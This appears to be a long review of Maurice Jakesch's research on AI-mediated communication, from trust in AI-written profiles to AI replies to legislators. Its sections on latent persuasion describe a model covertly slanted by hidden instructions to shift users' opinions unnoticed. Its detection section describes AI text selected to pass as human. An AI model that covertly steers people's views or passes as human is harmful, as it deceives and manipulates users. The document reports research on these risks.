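# Maurice Jakesch: education, research and academic career

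## Education and first research at Cornell

Maurice Jakesch is a computer scientist who studies how AI systems that suggest or write text change what people say, believe and trust. He earned his doctorate at Cornell University and has been Junior Professor of Computational Social Science at the Bauhaus-Universität Weimar, in Germany, since 2024.

According to Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's announcement of his appointment, Jakesch studied electrical engineering at ETH Zurich and information technology at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. At TU Munich he took philosophy of technology, and at Cornell his subject was information science. His Cornell dissertation examined the effects and risks of large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that write by repeatedly predicting the next word. He held a scholarship from the German Academic Scholarship Foundation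 and a fellowship from Cornell's Digital Life Initiative.

According to the same announcement, he held "various scientific positions" at MIT, Harvard and "the Leibniz Institute" (it doesn't specify which of the dozens of German institutes with that name), and worked on digital projects at Microsoft, GE, Facebook, the Boston Consulting Group and several start-ups. It gives no dates or job titles, so the order of these roles is unclear. The earliest entry on his page in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, is a 2019 paper on whether people trust a stranger less when they think AI wrote the stranger's profile.

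### AI-mediated communication

That paper came out of a joint Cornell and Stanford project that grew from research on Airbnb. *Hospitable language inspires trust in Airbnb customers* (Morris, 2017) reports that a Cornell group had asked what hosts write about themselves to win a guest's trust. The study's first author was Xiao Ma, then a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, the university's New York City campus. Raters agreed fairly well about which hosts sounded trustworthy, and the group published the profiles with their trust scores. If the wording of a profile affects trust, a program that writes profiles could affect it too. Naaman's lecture slides, *My AI must have been broken*, trace the whole project to the Airbnb study.

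In *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), Hancock, Naaman and Levy formally defined the field as communication between people in which a computer system changes, extends or writes messages on a person's behalf to achieve some goal. Their acknowledgments credit Ma with the phrase. Gmail's "smart replies", ready-made answers that a user can send with one click, are a clear example. A conversation with Siri or Alexa falls outside the definition because the assistant does not represent anyone. Facebook's news feed is also excluded. Its ranking algorithms affect what people see of each other, but Hancock and colleagues thought a definition that included them would be too broad to guide research.

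Systems within those limits can correct spelling or generate a whole message, and they can offer three replies to choose from or carry on a conversation almost unsupervised.

The label breaks with older research on online communication, which mostly assumed that senders produce their own words. If they do, a reader can treat tone, phrasing and even typing errors as evidence about the person. Once a machine may have produced them, that evidence could become useless, or readers could keep holding the sender responsible, as they did for spelling mistakes after spellcheckers arrived. Hancock and colleagues left the question open for experiments to settle.

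Mor Naaman, a professor of information science at Cornell Tech, led the project. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Mor Naaman* describes his field as technology, media and democracy, with a focus on how far people can trust the information around them. He co-authored every study Jakesch published from 2019 to 2021. The co-principal investigators were Karen Levy, Malte Jung and Jeff Hancock. Hancock, of Stanford's communication department, had spent years studying deception in online profiles. With Nicole Ellison and Catalina Toma, he had proposed that readers treat a self-presentation (a text in which people describe themselves, such as a dating, job or host profile) as a kind of promise that allows small embellishments but not large ones. It is unclear what happens to that promise when a program writes the text. Jakesch's contribution was to run the first experiments. He appears on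 Naaman's slides as a member of the team, and Hancock and colleagues thank him for ideas and feedback on their article.

### The 2019 profile experiments

*AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French et al., 2019), presented at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, reported three online experiments. Real Airbnb hosts had written all the profiles used in them. The researchers varied only what participants believed about who or what wrote the text, because they wanted to learn how people would react to AI authorship in future, not how well the text generators of 2018 could write. The design is clean because the profiles cannot differ in quality between groups, but the results concern suspicion of AI rather than AI writing itself.

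For the first experiment, the team recruited 527 US adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and analysed answers from the 389 who remained after attention checks and other filters. Everyone rated the same ten profiles, each 37 to 58 words long. Five had scored in the top 5% for trustworthiness in the earlier Airbnb study and five in the bottom 5%. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated whether the host would keep a clean and safe home, would care about a guest's needs and would not cheat or harm the guest. The average of the three answers was the trust rating.

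The control group saw ordinary profiles. The researchers told the other group that the site's AI system had written all the profiles from a little information supplied by the hosts. Those participants also watched a ten-second video of the fictitious system at work and saw a label above each profile as a reminder.

The story did not change how people judged hosts. Those who thought that AI had written all the profiles gave an average rating of 66.64, the same as the other group. The scale was sensitive enough to detect differences, since good profiles averaged 75.4 and poor ones 57.8.

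For the second experiment, Jakesch and colleagues changed one sentence of the instructions. They told 286 new recruits, of whom 197 remained after exclusions, that AI had written some of the profiles and hosts had written the others, without revealing which. Participants first placed each profile on a six-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated" and then rated the host. This time, the more they suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host. Each step towards "AI-generated" was associated with a drop in trust of about 2.5 points for the five profiles with a good record and under one point for the five with a poor record, perhaps because those hosts had less trust to lose.

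This evidence is weaker than it looks because the participants chose their own suspicion scores, so the influence could run the other way. Someone who dislikes a host may decide that the profile sounds mechanical. Answering a question about AI authorship also puts the idea in a person's mind, which could affect how they judge the host.

The third experiment dealt with both problems. The team preregistered it, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. They had 80 workers judge how machine-like 100 real profiles seemed, then kept the 15 that seemed most like AI and the 15 that seemed most human, all of middling trustworthiness. Each participant rated five of each kind. Of 323 recruits, 208 stayed in the analysis, split at random into four groups. The table gives the average ratings, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

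| What participants believed | Human-like profiles | AI-like profiles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote every profile (control group) | 69.3 | 71.1 | +1.8 |
| AI wrote some; no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 | −1.3 |
| AI wrote some; labels show which | 71.3 | 68.7 | −2.5 |
| AI wrote some; participants score their suspicion first | 69.4 | 66.2 | −3.2 |

The AI-like profiles did slightly better than the human-like ones in the control group, so they were not inherently worse, but they lost this lead in all three mixed groups. Jakesch and colleagues named this the "Replicant Effect", after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. Under this effect, readers distrust hosts whose profiles they suspect or know to be AI-written, but only when they believe they are seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles.

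The largest shift against the control group in this experiment was about five points, or three tenths of the standard deviation of individual ratings (16.7 points). The effect was clearest when a label or a question drew attention to authorship. The evidence is weakest for the group without labels. The AI-like profiles there scored less than one point below their control-group rating, and most of the reversal came from higher ratings for the human-like ones. The difference was statistically significant only in the model that allowed for some participants being more trusting overall, which is a sensible allowance when each person rates ten profiles. Naaman's slides summarize the finding as "suspicion was enough", a stronger claim than this group's results comfortably support.

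The team excluded between a quarter and somewhat more than a third of recruits in each experiment, and one of the filters removed people whose average trust ratings were unusually high or low. Filtering on the outcome being measured is not ideal, but it seems unlikely to have created the pattern, because the pattern is based on how the same person rated two kinds of profile.

Readers still distrusted the hosts when labels showed who had written each profile, so uncertainty about authorship cannot explain the distrust. Jakesch and colleagues preferred an explanation based on attention. When all profiles have the same origin, readers ignore it because it cannot help them choose between hosts. In a mixed set, they treat it as a clue, and people online tend to read a great deal into small clues. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but participants' written comments fit it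 loosely. Participants rarely called AI-written profiles inaccurate but often found them lacking in emotion or authenticity, and some resented the host for taking a shortcut. One called such profiles "a bit lazy" and wondered what else the host would be lazy about.

Participants also had similar ideas about what machine writing looks like, and applied them consistently to text that people had written. They took personal details and a chatty style as signs of a human writer, and lists of irrelevant facts as signs of AI. Jakesch told Dipietro (2019), in the Cornell press article *AI-generated profiles?*, that they also saw serious spelling mistakes as human. He suggested in the same article that companies could put an emblem on all text produced by AI. In his own data, labelled profiles scored about 2.4 points lower than the control group, a loss that falls on the host. Labels may still be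 right for the reader's sake, but hosts who can choose have a reason not to use them.

The experiments measured ratings rather than bookings and covered only one kind of website. Naaman lists a 2020 study by Wu and Kelly that found the same effect in dating profiles, and a 2022 study by Liu and colleagues on emails. The US National Science Foundation, which partly funded the project, includes in its records an abstract by Hohenstein and colleagues, who ran two randomised experiments with smart replies in live conversations. Pairs who used the replies rated each other as closer and more cooperative, but people whose partners suspected them of using the replies were rated less favourably. Using AI and seeming to use it can therefore have opposite effects, which an experiment without real AI text could not have shown.

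### Partisan news and manufactured trends

Jakesch's other early studies were also about what readers infer from the signals around a text, but in politics rather than lodging. Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's *Publications* lists two on political news. In the first, presented at the Computation + Journalism Symposium in 2019, he, Moran Koren, Anna Evtushenko and Naaman studied how much readers' judgments of a news item depend on the outlet and how much on the headline. They also looked at "expressive responding", which happens when people call a story true or false to support their side rather than because they believe it. This matters for surveys on misinformation because the same answer can reflect either partisan support or a mistaken belief. The second study, from 2020, was about how the reactions of a partisan crowd affect the way people evaluate news.

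After his laboratory studies, Jakesch turned to a real election campaign in *Trend Alert* (2021), written with Garimella, Eckles and Naaman. They investigated how supporters of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which won India's 2019 general election, pushed their messages onto Twitter's list of trending topics. The list shows hashtags that many people are using at the moment, so it appears to reflect public mood. The researchers joined 600 pro-BJP groups on the messaging app WhatsApp, monitored what organisers sent, and found evidence of 75 campaigns to manipulate hashtags. Organisers circulated a call to action with a list of ready-written tweets, and volunteers posted them together. *Trend Alert* reports that the campaigns produced hundreds of nationwide trends during the election.

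The case is awkward because the participants were real supporters. Much of the debate about manipulated platforms concerns bots and paid fake accounts, and a rule against those would not obviously cover a volunteer who copies a tweet from a list. The organisers controlled the message centrally, but nobody had to take part, so this can be called ordinary campaigning with better tools. However, users who saw the trend had no way to know that the tweets were scripted, and that seems the stronger consideration. In 2023, Schlessinger, Garimella, Jakesch and Eckles returned to coordinated campaigns of this kind to study how a place on the trending list itself affects a hashtag.

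### Values and harms: work with Microsoft researchers

Jakesch also studied how different groups prioritize values for "responsible AI", such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Companies, governments and universities had already published many lists of such values. The lists broadly agreed with one another, but it was unclear whether the public would have drawn them up the same way. Jakesch's 2022 paper with Zana Buçinca and the Microsoft researchers Saleema Amershi and Alexandra Olteanu, *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, compares the priorities of 743 people representative of the US population, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and 175 practitioners who work on AI.

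On the whole, practitioners rated the responsible-AI values as less important than the public did, and they prioritised different ones. Within the wider samples, women and Black respondents rated the values as more important than others did. Liberal-leaning respondents were more likely to prioritise fairness, and political outlook was a better predictor of this than experience of discrimination, which the researchers had reason to expect would matter especially. The practitioner sample is small, and respondents did not have to give anything up to rank values in a survey, so the results don't show what they would sacrifice for fairness or privacy in a real product. But the results do make it hard to treat a list drawn up by practitioners as a stand-in for what the public wants.

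Jakesch built the tool AHA! ("Anticipating Harms of AI") with Buçinca, Amershi, Olteanu, Chau Minh Pham and Marco Túlio Ribeiro, and the group first described it in 2023. For a planned use of an AI system, AHA! combines the ways the system might go wrong with the people it might affect, then has crowdworkers and a language model describe the harm that could follow. Across five test scenarios it yielded 4,113 examples, and the crowdworkers and the model together produced a more varied set than either did alone.

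## Doctoral experiments on language models, 2022 to 2023

Jakesch's Cornell dissertation was titled *Assessing the Effects and Risks of Large Language Models in AI Mediated Communication*. In it he argued from experiments that people may be unable to recognise text from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, that using such models to communicate could undermine trust, and that writing with a model that favours one opinion can change the writer's own. He concluded that society should manage these risks more systematically and democratically, and with better evidence. The claim about trust goes back to the 2019 profile experiments, while those about detection and opinion come from two papers he published in 2023.

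The exact date of Jakesch's dissertation is unclear. Waldron (2023) still called him a doctoral student in a Cornell article on 23 May 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, and Jakesch became a professor in Weimar in 2024.

### Can people recognise AI-written profiles?

People had written every profile in the 2019 experiments, so those experiments couldn't show whether readers would recognise real AI text. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman tested this in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (PNAS, 2023), which reports six experiments with 4,600 participants and 7,600 self-presentations. They collected real profiles from Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelancing site Guru, and trained language models on them to generate new ones. For Airbnb they used GPT-2, which is older and much smaller than GPT-3. For the other two sites they used a version of GPT-3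 with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model), compared with 175 billion in the full version.

Participants in the three main experiments knew that AI had written some of the profiles. Each read 12 or 16 profiles, half of them AI-generated, and rated them on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". They were right 50 to 52% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. For the dating profiles, the researchers offered half the participants a $3 bonus, on top of $1.40 in base pay, for getting at least nine out of twelve right. For the freelancers' profiles, half the participants learned after every answer whether it was correct. Neither the bonus nor the feedback helped, with those groups scoring 51.6% and 51.2% respectively. People who knew more about technology did no better. The scoring was a little crude, since the team counted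 "not sure" as suspicion of AI, but the full scale gave similar results.

The participants agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance (0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). Since they were rarely more accurate than guessing, they must have shared some mistaken ideas about what AI text looks like.

To find these ideas, Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that made people suspect AI with the features that AI-written profiles actually had. Repetitive text raised the odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't) of participants suspecting AI by 8%, but it raised the odds that AI had written the profile by 47%, so participants relied on this cue far too little. Grammatical problems raised the odds of suspicion by 5%, although they lowered the odds that AI had written the profile by 15%. Words about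 family made a profile seem human but had no significant connection with who had written it. When participants explained their choices, some took errors as a sign of a poor AI, while others thought only a person would make them.

Readers might have been more accurate with better cues. The team had asked 1,300 other people to mark profiles as nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. A simple rule attributed a profile to AI if at least one in three of these raters found it nonsensical or repetitive. It was right only 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for participants. This supports the view that misleading cues kept participants from using more useful ones. But the comparison favors the rule, because it pools two or three people's opinions of each profile, while each participant judged alone.

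If people rely on the same mistaken cues, a program can learn to exploit them. The team used the participants' judgments to train classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. They then generated a large number of new profiles and kept the 20% that the classifiers rated most likely to seem human. In three further experiments, people judged these profiles to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles by real people. One of the selected profiles, supposedly from a freelancer looking for work, begins "I am a mother of three and a grandmother of two." This is the most convincing part of the study because it tests the cues directly, and the team preregistered two of the three experiments. The researchers had only chosen among the models' outputs, not improved the models, so Jakesch and colleagues saw the result as a sign of human vulnerability rather than machine intelligence.

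Together with the 2019 results, this suggests that honest writers could lose trust when they use unusual words or make grammatical mistakes, because readers may wrongly suspect them of using AI. Carefully selected AI text could escape suspicion. This is an inference, since the PNAS experiments didn't measure trust.

### AI accents

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman doubted that ordinary notices disclosing AI-generated text would solve the problem, because users largely ignore them and it hardly seems necessary to attach one to every message with an autocorrected word. They suggested that designers could instead give AI text a recognisable dialect, or "AI accent", and avoid the informal language that people wrongly take as human. Readers could then recognise AI text by intuition, without looking for a label.

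But somebody who wants to deceive people would choose a model without the accent. Someone who uses AI to write an ordinary profile also has a reason to avoid it, just as Airbnb hosts have a reason to avoid labels. The idea seems more promising for automated services, where nobody presents the text as their own.

### What later detection studies found

The 50 to 52% result is now dated. The team released the first version of the paper in 2022, before ChatGPT, so few participants can have had much practice with AI text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025) describes a test with non-fiction articles from much newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Annotators who often used such models for writing detected AI articles accurately, even when the researchers had tried to disguise them. Annotators who rarely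 or never used the models did poorly and were too confident in their answers.

Jakesch's finding that feedback doesn't help people recognize AI-written text has held up least well. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants who were told after each pair whether they were right improved significantly and became better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. Those without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt surest. The task may have been easier than Jakesch's, because participants could compare two texts side by side and had 17 pairs to learn from rather than 12 single profiles. It's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the newer model and how much from the design. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study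 of Amazon reviews that accuse books of AI authorship, summarizes earlier research on GPT-3 and puts accuracy at only about 55% even after training.

In some kinds of writing, people could detect text from models close to GPT-3. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, asked people to judge who had written short justifications for moral and practical decisions. Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time when the AI texts came from one GPT-3.5 model and 71% when they came from its successor. Jakesch's models were trained on tens of thousands of real profiles like those they imitated, which probably made their imitations better than those of a general model used without further training. Garcia and colleagues also found that people agreed less with a judgment when they believed AI had made it, whoever the real author was. This resembles the distrust Jakesch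 found in 2019.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Jakesch also studied people who write with AI. In a 2023 study, Poddar, Sinha, Naaman and Jakesch had 200 people introduce themselves using an AI writing assistant, which suggests how a text could continue. They trained the assistant's language model to favour interests, work or hospitality as topics. According to the abstract in the NSF records, the results suggest that such assistants may change the topics their users talk about.

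*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment on whether an assistant could also change what its users think. In the experiment, 1,506 US adults wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. The paper received an honourable mention at the CHI conference in April 2023.

Jakesch's four co-authors were Naaman and three researchers new to Jakesch's work on AI-mediated communication. Advait Bhat, of Microsoft Research India, had studied how people write with biased text predictions. Daniel Buschek, of the University of Bayreuth, had studied how suggested phrases affect emails by native and non-native speakers of English. Lior Zalmanson, of Tel Aviv University, had co-written a study on the persuasive power of advice from algorithms and crowds. Waldron credits Jakesch with steering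 the model and building the experimental platform, but mentions Bhat, Buschek and Zalmanson only as contributors, so their individual roles are unclear.

The platform looked like a discussion on Reddit. A control group of 507 people wrote without help. Another 508 had a writing assistant whose suggestions favored social media, and 491 had one whose suggestions opposed it. When a participant paused for three quarters of a second, the software used GPT-3 to generate a continuation, which appeared letter by letter in grey. Participants could accept it word by word, request a different one or keep typing.

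Jakesch and colleagues used hidden instructions to make the model opinionated. They first placed a request to explain why social media is good (or bad) before the participant's text, but the model still followed participants who argued strongly for the other side. The team therefore inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Raters found that 86% of the model's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side, compared with 62% of suggestions that finished a sentence the participant had begun.

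The suggestions affected what people wrote. A separate group of 500 judges labelled the opinion in each sentence of the posts. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. Jakesch and colleagues report that participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. The press reported this as people being "twice as likely" to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant.

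That phrase overstates the effect. The figures come from a logistic regression, which normally gives ratios of odds rather than of probabilities. If 28% of sentences are favourable, the odds are 28 to 72, and doubling those odds raises the share to about 44%, not 56%. The same calculation takes critical sentences from 38% to about 55%, not 76%. Because the judges labelled sentences rather than people, the figures also don't show that twice as many people took the assistant's side. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the average post moved by 0.29 towards the assistant's view. That is an effect size (d) of 0.5, calculated as the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers. Jakesch and colleagues call 0.5 large, though by the usual convention it is medium.

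In a survey after the writing task, 35% of the control group said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinion the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19). Both effects are small, but they are better evidence of a change in opinion than the larger effect on the posts, because the assistant did not suggest answers to the survey.

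### Did people change their minds?

Most participants didn't accept the model's suggestions wholesale to finish sooner. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without the model, wrote 25% together with it and took 11.5% entirely from its suggestions. About a quarter accepted no suggestions. Convenience did play a part, though, since the effect on the posts was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. It was about half as large, but still significant, among those who spent four to six minutes. This comparison is only suggestive because participants chose how long to spend, and slow writers may differ from fast ones in other ways.

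Participants might also have been trying to please the researchers. To make this less likely, the team separated the main survey question from the writing task. Only about 14% of participants later guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, so such "demand effects" are unlikely to explain the result. This doesn't rule them out, because people don't always report their suspicions.

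Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Of those who probably shared its view, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Of those who probably opposed its view, 30% disagreed, but more than half still agreed. The question is a poor test because a suggestion can be reasonable and still one-sided, so these figures may exaggerate how much people missed. When asked about the assistant's influence on them, only 34% of those on its side and about 20% of those against it said that it had inspired or changed their argument.

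The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, because they worried that people would then feel bound to defend them. Random assignment to groups of about 500 should still make the groups' average starting opinions similar, so a difference between them afterwards is good evidence of an effect. But the researchers couldn't tell from this which people had changed their minds, so they asked participants at the end what they had believed before the discussion. The treatment had shifted those answers as well, by 14% of their standard deviation. People may have remembered their old opinions as closer to their new ones than they were. This also makes the sorting of participants by whether they agreed with the assistant less reliable.

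### Latent persuasion

Jakesch and colleagues named this kind of influence "latent persuasion", which arises because a model makes some views easier to express than others. They compared it with a "nudge", such as a default option on a form, which changes behaviour by making one choice more convenient. Unlike a form, which people can see, the opinions in a language model may be hidden even from its developers. Ordinary persuasion needs somebody who wants to persuade, but a model could favour a view by accident. The experiment tested a deliberate slant, so its results can't show how much an accidental one would matter.

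The team considered three explanations for the change of opinion. The simplest is that the assistant gave people arguments they hadn't thought of. Jakesch and colleagues doubted that this fully explained the change, because the effect already appeared in the first sentence and they expected arguments to persuade people gradually. This is fairly weak evidence, since the assistant could also offer a good argument in the first sentence.

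People may also have deferred to the assistant as they would to a person. Most participants thought it was knowledgeable, and even among those it contradicted, only 15% disagreed, which supports this explanation. But the researchers had presented it as a tool, and participants' comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

Jakesch and colleagues leaned towards a behavioural explanation, in which the suggestions interrupted people's thoughts and led them to consider, and sometimes write down, a view they might not otherwise have expressed. According to self-perception theory, people without firm opinions partly infer what they believe from what they do. The team pointed out that the effect was strong among people who accepted many suggestions. But people who already agreed with the assistant also accepted more of them, so this pattern doesn't settle whether the explanation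 is right.

The experiment's biggest weakness is that the control group saw no arguments. Reading a short list of points in favour of social media might have changed opinions just as much as writing with the assistant did. The experiment shows that a slanted assistant can shift opinions, but not that co-writing shifts them more than reading arguments would. Naaman told Waldron that co-writing feels like expressing your own thoughts with some help, and so "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

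The results also come from a single session on one topic, which the team chose partly because few people hold entrenched views on it. Waldron reports that the team saw the effect again with a different topic. The Bauhaus CSS Lab, Jakesch's group in Weimar, lists two further experiments on societal issues, published in 2026, with 2,582 participants in total. Nobody measured how long the 2023 shift lasted. Jakesch and colleagues, discussing the study's ethics, called it "likely transient" and no greater than the effect of everyday advertising. They later invited participants to a paid follow-up that explained the experiment.

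They nevertheless thought the experiment could underestimate the effect of real products. Most products have a weaker slant, but people use them for months, millions may use the same model, and others read what they write with it. Some of that text may become training data for later models and strengthen the slant. Each step is plausible, but the experiment tested none of them.

Jakesch and colleagues called on researchers and companies to monitor the opinions in language models and "engineer" them more carefully. They argued that developers had early tools for finding discriminatory or offensive text but nothing comparable for opinions on ordinary public questions. They left open which opinions a well-designed model should produce and wanted a broader democratic debate to decide, partly because companies and political groups could use the same simple instructions to promote a product or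 a policy.

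## Public attention and the move to Weimar

The co-writing experiment reached the national press and the US Senate within weeks of its presentation at the CHI conference in April 2023. In mid-May the Wall Street Journal ran an article headlined "Help! My Political Beliefs Were Altered by a Chatbot!" The blog beSpacific reposted its opening, in which Naaman, the paper's senior author, explains "latent persuasion" and warns that people may not know an assistant is influencing them. The article compares this influence to the way people sway one another through collaboration and social norms, though Jakesch and his co-authors had been less sure of that comparison.

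Jakesch commented on the study later that month in Waldron's Cornell article, saying that as these technologies become more powerful and more embedded in society, people might want to be more careful about "how we're governing the values, priorities and opinions built into them". Waldron described the experiment as the first to show that writing with an AI tool can change a person's opinions, and reported that the team was studying how the change happens and how long it lasts.

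Waldron also mentioned that some organisations planned a more conservative alternative to ChatGPT. This is a realistic example of a deliberately slanted assistant, but Jakesch's team assigned assistants at random, whereas people who can choose will often pick one that already agrees with them. Such an assistant might harden opinions more than it changes them, and the experiment can't show how much.

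### The Senate hearing

On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on rules for AI. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist known for his criticism of current AI. Marcus brought up the study, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

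Senator Josh Hawley had asked about elections. A different paper worried him, which found that language models trained on particular news sources could predict how those sources' audiences would answer opinion surveys. He feared that campaigns or foreign governments might use such predictions to work out how to influence voters. Altman agreed that this was a concern. Marcus then told Hawley that he had attached "two papers to make you even more concerned" to his written remarks, the Wall Street Journal article and the study behind it. Marcus thought the risk was worse than Hawley had suggested, because "the systems will directly, maybe not even intentionally, manipulate people".

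Marcus slightly misquoted the study's title as "Interacting with Opinionated Language Models Changes Users' Views" and described the study as "not yet published, not yet peer reviewed", although it had appeared the month before at CHI, a peer-reviewed conference. He didn't name any of its authors.

He was right that people may not notice the influence, since most participants hadn't. But he also said that the problem "comes back ultimately to data" and that scientists need to know what companies train their models on. The study gives little support for this, because the slant came from hidden instructions and a full list of the model's training data would not have revealed it. Hawley then moved on from the study to systems trained on personal data.

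Jakesch writes on his website that his insights "have been presented to the US Senate", and the lab's page at Bauhaus-Universität Weimar has similar wording. In a 2024 interview with the university, he said that the study "was cited in the U.S. Senate". The transcript supports "cited". "Presented" is defensible only in the sense that a witness told senators about the work, and readers could easily think that Jakesch had appeared before them.

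### The White House advisory council

Jakesch's website also mentions a presentation to a "White House Advisory Council", without naming the council or giving a date. The most likely candidate is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of outside scientists and executives, which held a public session on AI and society on 19 May 2023, three days after the Senate hearing. One of the speakers was Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell who published two studies with Jakesch that year.

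PCAST's minutes, *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023), do not mention Jakesch. Kreps told the council that her own experiments had found that most people can't tell AI-generated text from human writing. She also reported a field experiment testing whether AI could fake public support for a policy. She and her collaborators sent letters written by a language model, on subjects such as guns, health and schools, to members of Congress and 7,200 state legislators.

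The part of Kreps's talk closest to her work with Jakesch came at the end, when she suggested that language models could help legislators who have more mail than they can handle (slides, *The Perils and Prospects of Generative AI in Democratic Representation*, 2023). She and Jakesch had studied this problem, so some of their joint findings may well have informed the talk. But the record contains no presentation by Jakesch, and the link between his claim and this meeting is an inference.

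### Replies from legislators

The first of the two studies with Kreps, *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023), compared two ways of helping a legislator's staff answer letters. Jakesch was the third of four authors. The researchers built an email program called Dispatch and recruited 120 people in the US who had listed politics as a hobby. Each participant played a staff member and answered three letters from members of the public, on subjects such as health insurance and climate change. The letters were real ones that several people had sent through a service for contacting politicians.

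The team randomly split participants into three groups of 40. One group wrote without help. Another could type "@" to see five possible next sentences from GPT-3, and could highlight a point in the letter to get suggestions that answered it. The last group could press a button to get a complete draft and then edit it.

Afterwards, 1,000 other people rated whether replies were "helpful and reasonable", on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. They also rated unedited drafts and the generic automatic replies that legislators' offices had sent in an earlier field study. The ratings in the table are for replies without a notice of AI involvement.

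| Type of reply | Average time for three replies | Share of text from AI | Average length | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written without help | 16.4 minutes | none | 116 words | 0.57 |
| Written with sentence suggestions | 15.8 minutes | 51% | 91 words | 0.60 |
| Edited from a complete draft | 8.5 minutes | 76% | 88 words | 0.69 |
| GPT-3 draft, unedited | – | all | 74 words | 0.62 |
| Generic automatic reply | – | – | – | 0.24 |

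Complete drafts halved the time and produced the replies that readers liked best. Sentence suggestions saved no significant time, probably because people used the time they saved on typing to choose between options. Participants complained that some of these suggestions were repetitive or impersonal, and one found them "artificially uber-patriotic". However, participants who received sentence suggestions felt more strongly that they had written the emails themselves. Those who received complete drafts mostly acted as editors, and they sent the draft unchanged about a quarter of the time.

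The comparison with human writing is limited because the people who wrote without AI help were paid volunteers who didn't work for a legislator. The study therefore can't show that AI drafts are better than replies from experienced staff. Readers also judged replies to letters they hadn't written themselves. The comparison with generic replies is the most relevant in practice, because a busy office may otherwise send one, and readers rated them far below everything else.

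Half the readers saw a notice that an AI tool had generated parts of a reply. The notice lowered the rating of edited drafts from 0.69 to 0.65, which could be due to chance, and of unedited drafts from 0.62 to 0.56. Fu and colleagues treat the second drop as uncertain too and give a p-value of 0.07 (the probability of a difference at least this large if the notice had no effect). This seems to be a misprint, since their test statistic of 2.67 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008. So people probably marked down a reply when they learned that a machine had written it, much as readers had marked down Airbnb hosts in 2019. Even so, they rated an openly AI-written reply about as highly as one a person had written without help.

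Participants who had used complete drafts to write the replies were keen to have such a tool for their own email, but less comfortable with their legislators using it to answer them.

#### Do AI-written replies affect trust?

In *Can AI communication tools increase legislative responsiveness and trust in democratic institutions?*, published in the June 2023 issue of *Government Information Quarterly*, Kreps and Jakesch studied how using AI to answer constituents affects trust in legislators. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023) summarises the paper's two experiments. In the first, each participant read four replies to a constituent and said whether "the legislator can be trusted". A person had written one reply with AI support, AI had written another under close human oversight, and AI had written a third on its own. The fourth was either an ordinary human reply or a generic one.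 Some participants were told which replies AI had drafted.

All the replies involving AI earned more trust than the generic ones, especially when a person had helped write them. The second experiment compared relevant AI-drafted replies with ones that missed the point of the letter. This comparison matters because a tool that saves time also makes it easier to send a bad answer to thousands of people, and Fu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that repetitive AI text can damage constituents' trust in their representatives.

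The GovLab, a research group that works on technology in government, concluded that generative AI "increases constituent trust". That claim is too broad, because the clear gain is in comparison with a form letter. Kreps and Jakesch warned against overstating their results. Their first experiment has the same design as the readers' test by Fu and colleagues, with four replies per person and the same choice for the fourth. The two papers may therefore have used the same participants, in which case they report two measurements from one experiment and don't independently confirm each other.

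In 2023 the US House of Representatives made 40 ChatGPT licences available to its offices, and students on a course connected with The GovLab were already building a reply tool with a member's staff. The GovLab pointed out that faster replies don't mean politicians pay more attention to what people write.

Neither study, as reported, tested whether a draft changes the opinions of the person who edits it, but the co-writing experiment suggests that it could. A staff member who accepts three quarters of a draft may also accept its position on health insurance, which would then go out under the legislator's name.

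### Appointment in Weimar

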